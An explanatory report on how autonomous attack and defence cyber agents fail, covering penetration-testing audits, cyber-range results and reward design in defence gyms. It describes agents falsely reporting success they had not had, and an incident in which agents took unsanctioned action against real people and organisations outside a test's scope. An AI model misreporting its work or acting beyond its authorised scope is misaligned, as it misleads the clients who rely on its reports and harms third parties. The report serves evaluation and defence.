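# How autonomous cyber agents fail and how those failures can be measured before deployment

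## What is an autonomous cyber agent, and what counts as a failure?

An autonomous cyber agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in a computer network without a person approving each step. Attack agents look for weaknesses in a network and exploit them. Defence agents watch a network and act to stop or limit an attack. An attack agent may work for a criminal or for the network's owner, who wants to find the weaknesses. An attack authorised by the owner for this purpose is called a penetration test. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) distinguishes penetration testing from routine vulnerability scanning, which lists possible weaknesses but does not exploit them.

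The older automated tools that security staff use are fairly predictable. Someone can list in advance every action a conventional scanner might take, and the operator's settings determine which machines it will touch. By contrast, Happe and colleagues argue that nobody can list beforehand everything an agent built on a general-purpose AI model may try, and that the effects of its actions are open-ended. People therefore have to run such an agent and observe it to learn how it fails.

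### The loop

The agent works in a loop. It observes something about the network, decides what to do, acts, and uses the result to decide what to do next. A run is one complete attempt at one task, however many times the agent repeats the loop.

CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition for defence agents, is a small defensive example. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes its simulated network, which supports a factory and has an intruder inside from the start. Suppose the agent sweeps the network and sees signs of trouble on one office computer. It examines that machine closely, finds the intruder and tries to remove it. This works only if the intruder doesn't yet have full control of the machine. If removal fails, the agent can restore the machine to a clean state, which works even against full control but loses the agent points.

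An attacking agent might work for a firm that a hospital hires to find out whether someone on its guest network could reach the appointment records. The agent lists the machines that respond, notices that one seems to run old software, and tries to exploit a known flaw in it. The attempt fails, and the error suggests that someone has already fixed the flaw. The agent then looks for another route through the remaining machines, and continues until it reaches the records or gives up and writes its report. The hospital's contract sets the scope, which is the set of systems and people the agent may target and the kinds of action it may take.

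### Reinforcement learning and language models

Developers build these agents in two main ways. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A language-model agent uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to read text, plan and call software tools.

A reinforcement-learning agent in CAGE Challenge 2 sees a coded summary of what its monitoring has picked up. At each step it picks one action from a fixed list of 145, most of them a handful of moves (examine, set a decoy, remove, restore) paired with a particular machine. Then it receives a score:

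reward = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − B − 10 × I

H is the number of ordinary computers under the attacker's full control. The formula subtracts one from H because the attacker starts with a machine that the defender can never win back. S is the number of servers under the attacker's full control, B is 1 if the defender restores a machine in that step, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupts the server that runs the factory. A perfect game scores zero. In training, the agent plays repeatedly while an algorithm shifts its behaviour towards choices that lose fewer points.

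Those weights shape what the agent learns. It loses 0.1 points for each step an intruder is on an office computer, one point for each step an intruder is on a server, and one point for each restore. Counting only these penalties, a restore must prevent ten steps of intrusion on an office computer to offset its own penalty, but only one on a server. The restore penalty is the same whether the machine is idle or someone is halfway through a day's work on it, which a human defender would want to know before restoring it.

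A language-model agent takes text as input, such as command output, log entries, web pages and documents it finds along the way. It can take any action it can express as a command or a call to one of its tools, so it isn't limited to a list of 145 actions. Its developers train the underlying model on vast amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Most of this training happens before the agent is used on a particular network, and it doesn't have to focus on hacking. Happe and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be very good at cybersecurity without specific training for it.

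*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with more parts, in which the agent plans, acts, reflects and improves, and a memory carries facts from one step to later ones. The survey grades autonomy from Level 0, where a system gives a single answer to a single request, to Level 4, where it plans, acts and learns continuously. A penetration-testing agent left alone overnight would be at about Level 3, where it plans, acts and reflects with little oversight.

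Each design has its own weaknesses. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most defence agents still rely on reinforcement learning. These agents are good at quick tactical choices, for example picking a containment action (a step that cuts something off, such as isolating a computer). They struggle when a task requires reasoning about context or when the network looks unfamiliar. Language models have broad knowledge and can write code for situations nobody foresaw, but testers cannot list everything they might do.

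### Why the work is hard

An agent sees only the parts of a network that its sensors, tools and access allow, and has to infer the rest. CAGE Challenge 2 tested this with an opponent that does nothing. A good defender should work out that it faces no threat and leave the machines alone.

The attacker keeps acting while the defender responds. Once the attacker in CAGE Challenge 2 has exploited a machine, its next move is certain to give it full control unless the defender removes it first, so a response that would have worked fails if it comes one step late. Different attackers also follow different strategies. One simulated attacker knows the network's layout and heads straight for the factory server, while another explores each part of the network in turn. Kiely and colleagues found that the defenders' strategies varied with the attacker they faced, which means that an agent has to guess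 which attacker it faces as well as where that attacker is.

Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. A simulation resets for every run, but on a real network, a defender that wipes a machine may destroy unsaved work and the traces an investigator needed, and an attack agent that sends data or a message outside cannot recall it. Even normally harmless actions can do damage in the wrong place. Happe and colleagues give the example of an ordinary network scan, which can have catastrophic results when it reaches a power plant's delicate control systems.

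### Four senses of failure

People who say a cyber agent "failed" may mean any of four things, and a test that catches one can miss the others.

The simplest failure is that the agent does not do the task. For example, the attack agent never reaches the records, or the defence agent never evicts the intruder.

An agent may also falsely report success, for example by saying that it reached a database when the login failed, or that a machine is clean when an intruder is still there. To catch this, testers need ground truth, a record of what happened in the test network that does not depend on the agent's reports.

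An agent can complete its task by harmful or unauthorised means. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents working on a hacking exercise in July 2026 had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. A score based only on whether the agents solved the exercise would not have revealed these actions.

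Finally, an agent can succeed at a task in testing but fail at it once deployed. A defence agent may excel in a cyber gym, a simplified simulation in which agents train over many short games, and then fail on a network with a different layout. An attack agent may do well in a test only because no one tried to stop it. AISI has acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

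Three more terms describe where failures come from or why people miss them. Bias is a consistent lean in an agent's choices that the evidence does not justify. Contextual judgement is the ability to weigh evidence, authority and consequences in a particular situation. Opacity is the lack of a reliable way for people to tell why an agent did what it did. An opaque agent can still do its job well, but Happe and colleagues observe that opacity complicates both the safety review before deployment and the inquiry after an accident.

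### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to language models

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the finals of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Teams entered "cyber reasoning systems", programs that found and repaired software flaws and exploited flaws in their rivals' systems, without human supervision. They used techniques such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input until it breaks. The systems handled only the file formats and classes of flaw that the rules specified in advance. Dotterrer and colleagues judge that the methods were too closely fitted to the competition to handle varied software or unpredictable networks.

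The CAGE challenges moved the contest from single programs to whole simulated networks. Of the three held by 2023, two involved defending a small company network and one involved a network of drones with several defenders at once. In the second challenge, the organisers could evaluate sixteen of the eighteen entries, and ran each of those 1,000 times against every attacker at each of three game lengths. The most capable type of entry had one component that identified the attacker and handed control to a specialist trained against it. This design is sensible when the possible attackers are known, as they were here, since all of them followed fixed rules.

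Language-model agents appeared after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Happe and colleagues, people in 2023 used models mainly to gather information and as interactive helpers, and GPT-3.5 showed little hacking skill. During 2024 and 2025, models became able to call tools and then to reason at length, and some prototypes matched junior penetration testers. Around November 2025, a new generation of general-purpose models came out, and the success rate of one existing agent, cochise, rose 16- to 25-fold.

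By then criminals and spies had the same technology. Dotterrer and colleagues date the first documented autonomous cyber attack to September 2025, when Anthropic detected an agent built on its model Claude breaking into several networks almost independently. The agent used open-source testing tools and made reasoning mistakes but still got in. JadePuffer followed in July 2026, and Happe and colleagues describe it as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model performed from start to finish.

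### Capability in December 2026

AISI measures attack agents on cyber ranges, test networks of real or virtual machines running real software. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. Its builders had planted a route for the attacker to find. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved its hardest range, which has stronger security controls and no planted route.

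GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a cyber range built by AISI, in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median solve of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra; the five hours in the title are from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer.

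Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. Automated controls protected the network, but no security team was watching and responding. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details. The result is therefore strong evidence that these models can move through a hardened network and take it over, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside or stay hidden. AISI also calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a solved test does not show what else the models could have done.

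GPT-6 Astra never failed a completed run of Zero Energy, but other tests still leave it room to improve. The testing company Irregular ran the model on FrontierCyber, a set of attack challenges that use real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models are clearly becoming able to complete longer tasks. AISI tracks the length of task, measured in human expert time, that models complete with 80 per cent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, that it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

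Defence agents have spread more slowly. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that one person with little equipment can launch an attack agent, while an organisation must integrate and validate a defence agent and get several departments to agree to it. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly complained in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The British government has begun trials of advanced models in its own cyber defence (*When AI Leaves the Lab*). The feared wave of attacks had not arrived by early November either. Officials saw a surge in the number of flaws that vendors were finding, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

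### What greater skill changes

Greater skill mostly removes failures to finish a task. An agent that can recover from a dead end and build a missing tool will complete tasks that its predecessor could not, as happened on Zero Energy within a few months.

The same abilities can make an agent's mistakes more harmful. A weak attack agent that strays outside its scope will usually fail there too and do little damage, but a strong one may succeed. Before the July incident, AISI had given agents open internet access, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. If a defence agent misreads the evidence, greater speed and wider permissions let it disconnect more of a company before anyone steps in.

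False reports may also become harder to catch. A better model writes a more convincing account of what it did, and a manager who has found the last twenty reports accurate has less reason to check the next one against the evidence. Happe and colleagues expect companies to prefer fully autonomous tools and give up human oversight, which would leave fewer people to catch false reports.

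## Why do attack agents fail to finish a task, or report success they have not had?

An attack agent's own report is the easiest evidence to obtain about how a run went, and often the only evidence a client sees. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the reliability of these reports by running three penetration-testing systems on 20 tasks and auditing all 360 runs by hand. The systems reported success in 132 runs, but only 69 of those (about 52 per cent) had succeeded.

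### The audit

For each task, the researchers put a program with a publicly known flaw on an isolated machine. The flaws dated from 2014 to 2023. The researchers gave the agent access to the machine, the flaw's catalogue number and a concrete goal, such as returning the contents of a particular file. The agent could not see the program's source code or settings. This is a much narrower job than a full penetration test, because the agent only has to exploit a known flaw on one machine, without discovering a new flaw or moving across a network.

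The three systems differ in how much they leave to a person. PentestGPT proposes each step, and a human operator carries it out and reports the result back. PentestAgent runs its own commands. EnIGMA also works alone, but its developers built it for capture-the-flag contests, where players solve security puzzles and prove success by finding a hidden piece of text. Yu and colleagues ran each system with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.1, and gave every combination three attempts at each task.

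A run counted as a success only if it produced the required evidence by exploiting the named flaw. The auditors rejected unsupported claims, odd responses from the target that proved nothing, and answers that the agent had guessed or reached by an unrelated route. Some of the 63 rejected reports may therefore have contained a correct answer. A client would still want them rejected, because a report that identifies the wrong flaw leads to the wrong repair.

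The best combination, PentestAgent with GPT-5.1, succeeded in 19 of its 60 runs and solved half the tasks at least once in three attempts. PentestGPT with GPT-4.1 did worst, succeeding in 4 of 60 runs.

### Where the runs stalled

Yu and colleagues divide the work into five phases:

1. Target discovery: the agent finds the machine and identifies what is running on it.
2. Attack-surface verification: it confirms the particular page or service through which it can reach the flaw.
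3. Precondition establishment: it obtains whatever the attack needs first, such as a login session.
4. Exploit triggering: it sets off the flaw.
5. Result verification: it collects the proof.

For each of the 291 failed runs, the auditors picked the phase that contained the main obstacle. If an agent chose the wrong page and then sent it a dozen useless requests, the auditors attributed the failure to the choice of page.

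Nearly three-quarters of the failures occurred in two phases, attack-surface verification (114 runs) and exploit triggering (102). Another 46 runs stalled over preconditions, 18 at target discovery and 11 at result verification. The agents could usually find the machine but had difficulty applying general knowledge of a flaw to the particular installation.

The auditors also labelled why each run failed, using nine root causes grouped into four failure modes. One run can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

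| Failure mode | Root cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and grounding | Links the flaw to the wrong program, page or precondition | 42.6% |
| Knowledge and grounding | Knows the flaw but cannot build a working attack | 80.8% |
| Planning and path control | Drifts away from the relevant line of attack | 56.0% |
| Planning and path control | Repeats a failed step within the run | 66.7% |
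| Planning and path control | Repeats a failed approach from an earlier run | 35.7% |
| Execution and tool use | Uses a suitable tool wrongly | 39.9% |
| Execution and tool use | Assumes software or files that are not there | 56.4% |
| Evidence and verification | Gets most of the way but does not obtain the final proof | 7.9% |
| Evidence and verification | Applies the wrong test of success | 49.8% |

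Some of these mistakes are very basic. In one run, EnIGMA mistook a flaw in a network-monitoring program for one in a database tool, and went looking for that tool. In another, it retried a failed edit after an error message had warned against doing so. About three-quarters of the runs that drifted also repeated a step that had already failed.

The failure in the last row of the table causes many false reports. In one PentestGPT run, the target answered an attack with an error message, and the system carried on as though the attack had worked. The auditors found a wrong test of success in 145 failed runs, more than twice the number of false reports, so agents often accepted bad evidence partway through a run without going on to claim success at the end. EnIGMA accounts for 81 of the 145 runs. This may be partly because it was built for capture-the-flag contests, where finding the hidden text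 proves success and an agent seldom has to judge weaker evidence.

How far can the labels be trusted? Two of the authors independently labelled the same 60 failed runs, compared notes, settled on the nine categories and then labelled all 291. A third expert joined them on disputed cases, and the majority decided. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

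κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.71 on the first 60 runs and 0.65 on the full set. The first figure is slightly inflated because it was calculated after the original labels had been translated into the shared categories. In that first round, agreement was lowest on wrong assumptions about available software (0.57) and failure to build a working attack (0.59), both common causes of failure. The 80.8 per cent figure is far enough above the others that it would still rank first despite some mislabelling, but small differences lower down the ranking mean little.

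The row on repeating an approach from an earlier run describes a missing feature more than a mistake. The three attempts at each task were independent, and PentestGPT and EnIGMA keep their memory only in the text the model is currently working from, so they could not learn from earlier attempts.

### Measuring partial progress

A success rate gives the same zero to a run that nearly worked and a run that never got started. Yu and colleagues therefore list the milestones in each task and calculate a run's effective progress:

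effective progress = milestones validly reached / milestones in the task

Milestones are states the agent must reach, such as having confirmed that the flaw is present. The agent can reach them by any valid route. Repeated attempts and unsupported claims add nothing to the score. A successful run scores 1.

One task, for example, involves a server that stores software packages. The task's six milestones are to identify the program, find the relevant part of it, confirm the flaw, prepare the attack, set it off and extract the proof. Suppose one agent identifies the program, spends the rest of the run in the wrong part of it and then announces success. It scores 1/6. Suppose another reaches the first five milestones, cannot retrieve the proof and admits it. It scores 5/6. Both runs failed, but developers need to fix how the first agent explores a program and how the second brings back results.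 The false claim does not affect the first agent's score, so testers need to count false reports separately.

The metric weights every milestone in a task equally, although the milestones are not equal. Tasks have between four and nine milestones, so identifying the target counts for 0.25 on the shortest task and 0.11 on the longest.

PentestAgent's average progress rose from 0.472 with GPT-4.1 to 0.601 with GPT-5.1. Because every success scores 1, it is possible to work back to the average for the failed runs alone:

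(average progress − success rate) / (1 − success rate)

This comes to 0.41 with GPT-4.1 and 0.42 with GPT-5.1. The newer model finished more runs, but its failed runs got hardly any further than the older model's. That may be partly because the tasks left unsolved were harder.

### Missing skill and poor planning

An agent that cannot build a working attack may lack the skill, or it may have picked the wrong attack to build. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* by reading 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five systems. In 42 per cent, the agent described the right approach but failed to carry it out, for instance because it lacked a tool or got the syntax wrong. In the other 58 per cent, the agent had shown earlier in the run that it had the tools and knowledge, but it searched badly or lost track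 of what it had found.

Better tools helped, as they should if the first group of failures came from a lack of skill. When the researchers gave PentestGPT the missing documentation for its tools, its score on 104 short web challenges rose from 27 to 38 per cent. The balance between the two kinds of failure depends on the length of the task. On the web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, better tooling resolved 68 per cent of failures. On GOAD, a practice network of five Windows machines where attacks take five to ten linked steps, 79 per cent of failures persisted despite it.

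Premature commitment, in which the agent settles on one line of attack before exploring properly and then stays with it, made up 16 per cent of the failures. On one hard practice machine, PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords and tried 47 times to crack them without success. By then the run had filled so much of the model's context window that it never went back to examine the passwords' format, which pointed to a way past the login without any cracking. Deng and colleagues argue that agents do this because they cannot tell whether a path needs another 3 steps or another 30. Human testers can't tell either, but they usually try something else after repeated failures.

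Their own system, PentestGPT v2, tries to supply that judgement with a difficulty score for each path:

difficulty = 0.3 × H + 0.3 × (1 − E) + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × (1 − S)

H is the estimated number of steps remaining, scaled against the other open paths. E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the model's context window already in use, and S is the success rate on this path so far. The agent goes back to gathering information when the score is high and continues on the path when it is low. If a path still scores above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent drops it. On 13 practice machines, PentestGPT v2 followed a path for an average of 5.1 steps before changing course, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT.

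Agents can also fail by giving up too early. One of the 13 machines used a communication protocol with no public documentation. PentestGPT v2 found the right service but abandoned it after three failed attempts. The score could not distinguish a hopeless path from one that needed a new idea.

The people who sorted the failures in this study were also building a product to fix the larger group, which is one reason for caution. Another is that Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who have a rival system, got much lower results from PentestGPT v2 in *MazeRunner*. They argue that its published scores were inflated because the agent could search the internet for other people's solutions. They saw the same premature commitment on newly released machines, so Deng and colleagues are not the only ones to report it. *MazeRunner* also describes the opposite mistake, in which an agent misreads the cause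 of a failure and drops a path that would have worked.

Agents can fail even with a good plan. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt two multi-step attacks on a Windows test network, either planning for themselves or following an expert's plan. The agents completed a larger share of the steps with the expert's plan, but they still failed often. They issued faulty commands and mishandled credentials, and the test environment was unstable.

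### Losing track between stages

Each stage of a network attack depends on what the agent found in the previous one. The agent has to remember which password belongs to which account, which logged-in sessions are still open, and which machines it can use to reach others. In the hospital test described earlier, an agent might find a valid password, try it on the wrong server, and conclude that the password is useless.

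A review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026 repeatedly found that agents lose credentials, sessions and routes between stages, or attach them to the wrong machine or account, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*. The reviewers, at California State University, San Bernardino, trace most failed moves between machines to an out-of-date picture of the network. They also cite a benchmark in which only 31 per cent of attempts worked from end to end.

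Even an agent with a perfect memory would show some of that drop. If an attack has seven stages and an agent completes each one 90 per cent of the time, it completes the whole attack only 48 per cent of the time. Losing state lowers that rate further, because one forgotten password can make every later stage fail.

Attack agents fail partly because a language model has limited space for text, called its context, and a long run fills it with command output. In a controlled test by Deng and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94 to 78 per cent when the context was 60 per cent full, and to 61 per cent when it was 80 per cent full. They also found forgotten information in 18 per cent of failed runs, making it the most common planning problem.

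The obvious remedy is to store the facts separately. PentestGPT v2 records machines, credentials and sessions in a database, and adding this memory system raised its result on GOAD from three machines to four. Markovic reports a much larger gain for Incalmo, a research system that reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best competitor did so in 3. But Li and colleagues point out that Incalmo relies partly on scripts written in advance, so better record-keeping may not explain the whole difference.

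An agent that cannot get from one stage of an attack to the next may still produce many findings. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left an agent using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash running on a test network for eight hours. It made 22 valid findings, about four times the average for human testers working without AI. But it never gained a foothold on any machine in the internal network, where 3 of the 20 human testers had findings. When another 20 testers worked with the same AI, 13 got that far.

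### Which failures do stronger models remove?

The best models of December 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, so agents can now exceed the 50 per cent that Yu, Li and colleagues recorded. When Li and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, all but one of the systems they tried took over every practice target that had an old, well-documented flaw. The model often recognised the target and recalled a published solution, which helped. It did much worse on ten practice machines released in 2026. With Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, it completed 34.2 per cent of the subtasks and took full control of none of the machines. With MazeRunner, which keeps its tasks and clues in a separate store, it completed 47.7 per cent and took full control of two.

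Newer models are clearly better at building attacks, the most common difficulty in the 360-run audit. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) gives scores on ExploitBench, a test of this skill: 57.2 for Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Agents' difficulty in finding the right place to attack has been harder to fix. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1 per cent of the flaws without hints and 33.0 per cent with hints about where to look. Without hints, it therefore missed about half the flaws it was able to exploit because it explored poorly. Even with hints, it failed to exploit about two-thirds of the flaws.

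The evidence on planning has changed most. Deng and colleagues wrote that planning failures persist regardless of the model, and their early results seemed to support this. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised scores on the short web challenges from 27–39 per cent to 40–49 per cent, but took each of the five systems only one machine further on GOAD. AISI has since reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before. GPT-6.2 Astra's unbroken record on Zero Energy is further evidence of improvement. An agent that regularly forgot its passwords or kept pursuing dead ends could not get these results, so stronger models do reduce these failures. But the newer Mythos Preview still failed 4 of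 its 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which is a high failure rate for a client paying for one test.

It is much less clear that stronger models report more truthfully. In the audit by Yu and colleagues, switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 cut PentestGPT's use of a wrong test of success from 18 of 56 failed runs to 3 of 45. In EnIGMA, the same switch raised it from 38 of 47 failed runs to 43 of 48, so the software around the model evidently matters a great deal. Scores on cyber ranges count completed attacks, so they don't show how often the newest models misreport the runs they fail.

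### What a false report costs the client

Suppose the hospital's agent reports that it reached the appointment records through an outdated server, when it had only received an error page and mistaken it for proof of access. The hospital replaces the server. When the testing firm runs the agent again, the attack fails, and the agent reports that the vulnerability is fixed. The real route, perhaps a password that works on two machines, is still open. The agent never looked for it because it had counted the job as done, and the hospital now has a reason to stop looking too.

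A failed search can mislead a client in a similar way. If the agent looks for a flaw in the wrong part of a program and truthfully reports that it found nothing, the client may wrongly conclude that the program is safe.

False findings also take up the time of the people who check them. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications, each with a demonstration attack that they had run. A second round of agents halved the list, but when the researchers checked the rest by hand, they still found many false positives. Some of the flaws existed only in test copies of the applications that the agents had set up themselves, so a working demonstration is weak evidence if the agent also built its target.

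Yu and colleagues recommend using a separate check to decide whether a run succeeded. Fixed rules would compare the raw output with the evidence the task requires, and a language model would help only where the output is ambiguous. The review of the 111 studies also warns against letting one model both carry out an action and judge the result. Using a second copy of the same model as the judge is an imperfect safeguard, since it may make the same mistakes. Mamun and colleagues used the same underlying model as both planner and judge, but they checked every verdict in the expert-plan runs against the logs.

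Such checks are easiest on a test network, where the builders already know the correct answers. The hospital doesn't know them, but it can plant a harmless file among the records beforehand and require the agent to return the file's contents. It can also ask for the raw output behind each finding, since the agent's explanation may not match what it did.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 159 professionals who use language models, and 74.8 per cent said they substantially verify a model's output before basing further tests on it. In a fully autonomous test, no person checks the model's output during the run, so the agent can build hours of work on a step that failed.

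## How does bias enter an agent's decisions?

Bias is an agent's tendency, unjustified by the evidence, to favour particular actions, targets or conclusions across many runs. An attack agent that forgets a password in one run and misreads an error message in the next has instead made two unrelated mistakes.

Testers can usually show easily that an agent has a preference, but showing that the preference is unjustified is harder. A defence agent that checks the factory server ten times as often as an office computer has a strong preference, but the server may well need the extra checks. To call the preference a bias, a tester has to compare it with other evidence, such as how often each technique works or which machines the attacker actually controlled.

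Bias can come from the reward used to train an agent, from the opponents and data it encountered in training, or from existing tendencies in its underlying language model. Researchers have studied the reward most closely.

### Bias from the reward

People chose the penalties in CAGE Challenge 2's scoring formula by judgement, but an agent trained on the formula trades them off as if their relative sizes were exact. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, point out several penalties that look wrong. The penalty per step for losing the factory server is no larger than for losing any other server, although an attacker who holds it is much closer to stopping the factory. The penalty for restoring an office computer is large relative to the harm that restoring it prevents, so the agent learns to leave office computers alone, even though the attacker has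 to go through them to reach anything else.

Bates and colleagues trained defence agents with five reward functions in two cyber gyms to find out how much the reward matters. In the first gym, Yawning Titan, the network is a chain of 2 to 50 machines, and the attacker enters at a fixed point and spreads along it. The attacker attacks in 90 per cent of steps and does nothing in the rest, and its attacks always succeed. In the main experiments, the defender can scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. The second gym, MiniCAGE, is a faster version of the CAGE Challenge 2 network. It uses the attacker that heads straight for the factory server.

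| Reward function | What the defender receives at each step in Yawning Titan |
|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised |
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine |
| Complex dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine, −0.5 for a restore, −0.25 for a decoy |

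A sparse reward is zero except in a few situations, while a dense one changes with almost everything that happens. The complex reward in the last row is modelled on those that cyber gyms normally use. In MiniCAGE, the researchers used the challenge's formula as the complex reward, adapted the three sparse rewards to the new network, and left out the dense negative one. For each combination of reward, network and turn order, they trained 25 agents from scratch and tested each agent over 1,000 games of 100 steps.

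### A perfect score with an intruder inside

Agents trained on different rewards need to be compared on the same score, but the usual score can miss compromises. The gym counts compromised machines at the end of each step, after both the attacker and the defender have moved. If the attacker takes a machine and the defender restores it in the same step, the count does not change. On a real network, the attacker might have copied files or passwords in between.

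Bates and colleagues therefore use a ground-truth score, which takes the larger of two counts:

ground-truth score = max(machines compromised during the step, machines compromised at its end)

Suppose the attacker holds two machines and takes a third, and the defender then restores one. The end-of-step count is 2, but the ground-truth score is max(3, 2) = 3. A game's score is the average over all its steps, and lower is better.

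The two ways of counting can give very different results. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first in each step, agents trained on the sparse positive reward earned 100 points out of 100. Their ground-truth score was 0.90, meaning the attacker held a machine at some moment in nine steps out of ten. No defender could have done better, because the attacker attacks in 90 per cent of steps and succeeds before the defender can respond.

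Averages can also hide rare disasters. For this reason the researchers report tail risk, the average result in the worst 5 per cent of games. When a low result X is bad, as with a reward, the formula is:

tail risk = E[X | X ≤ q]

Here E means the average, and q is the cutoff for the lowest 5 per cent of results. A high number of compromised machines is bad, so the calculation averages the highest 5 per cent instead.

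A hypothetical agent plays 100 games. It averages one compromised machine in each of 95 games, and 2, 3, 3, 5 and 7 in the other five. Its overall average is 1.15, and its tail risk, the average of its five worst games, is (2 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 7) / 5 = 4. A more consistent agent that averages 1.5 in every game has a worse overall average but a tail risk of only 1.5. A company that could not survive losing several machines at once might sensibly choose the more consistent agent.

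### Fifty machines

On the 50-machine chain, with the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on the sparse positive reward reached the optimum of 0.90 compromised machines. Agents trained on the complex reward averaged 10.05, and the best of them averaged 1.89.

Agents trained on the dense negative reward did slightly worse than those trained on the complex reward, averaging 12.53, even though the dense negative reward doesn't penalize restores and decoys as the complex reward does. So the complex reward's results can't be explained just by penalties that make agents hold back when they should act. The dense negative reward subtracts one point per compromised machine, which is almost exactly what the ground-truth score counts, so a reward can match the goal closely and still be hard to learn from.

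Bates and colleagues found that on a 10-machine chain, a dense reward rewritten with positive numbers did about as badly as the original, so the minus signs were not to blame. They also found that adding a constant to the sparse reward could disrupt training with the standard software, because training then mostly corrected large errors in the agent's forecasts of future reward and did little to improve its behaviour. Dense rewards on a long chain produce much bigger totals, so they may have disrupted training in the same way. Some of the gap between 0.90 and 10.05 is therefore probably due to failed training rather than a learned bias, but the experiment does not show how much.

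A sparse reward can fail too. The sparse negative reward, which penalises only the loss of the whole network, led to an average of 22.84 compromised machines. As the defender improves, total loss becomes rare and the agent has nothing left to learn from. The sparse positive reward avoids this because every game starts with a clean network, so the agent collects points from the beginning and can learn from the change when they stop.

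The winning policy, learned by agents trained on the sparse positive reward, would be very disruptive for the people using the machines. When the attacker moved first, these agents restored a machine in every one of the 100 steps. Agents trained on the complex reward did so in about 81 steps, averaged over all network sizes. The sparse reward gives an agent no reason to avoid disrupting users.

### The CAGE network: a better average and a worse tail

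In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive reward again gave the better average, but this time with more bad games. The figures below are for 100-step games.

| Measure | Sparse positive reward | CAGE's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average compromised machines | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Tail risk | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Times the attacker gained full control of an office computer | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Times it gained full control of a company server | 1.31 | 21.80 |
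| Times it gained full control of the factory server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Times it disrupted the factory server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Restores of office computers | 62.93 | 16.31 |
| Restores of company servers | 3.01 | 57.36 |

The difference in averages is small, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap slightly. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment with DQN instead of their main learning algorithm, PPO. With DQN, the averages were 1.48 and 1.57, and the tail risks were 2.97 and 2.32.

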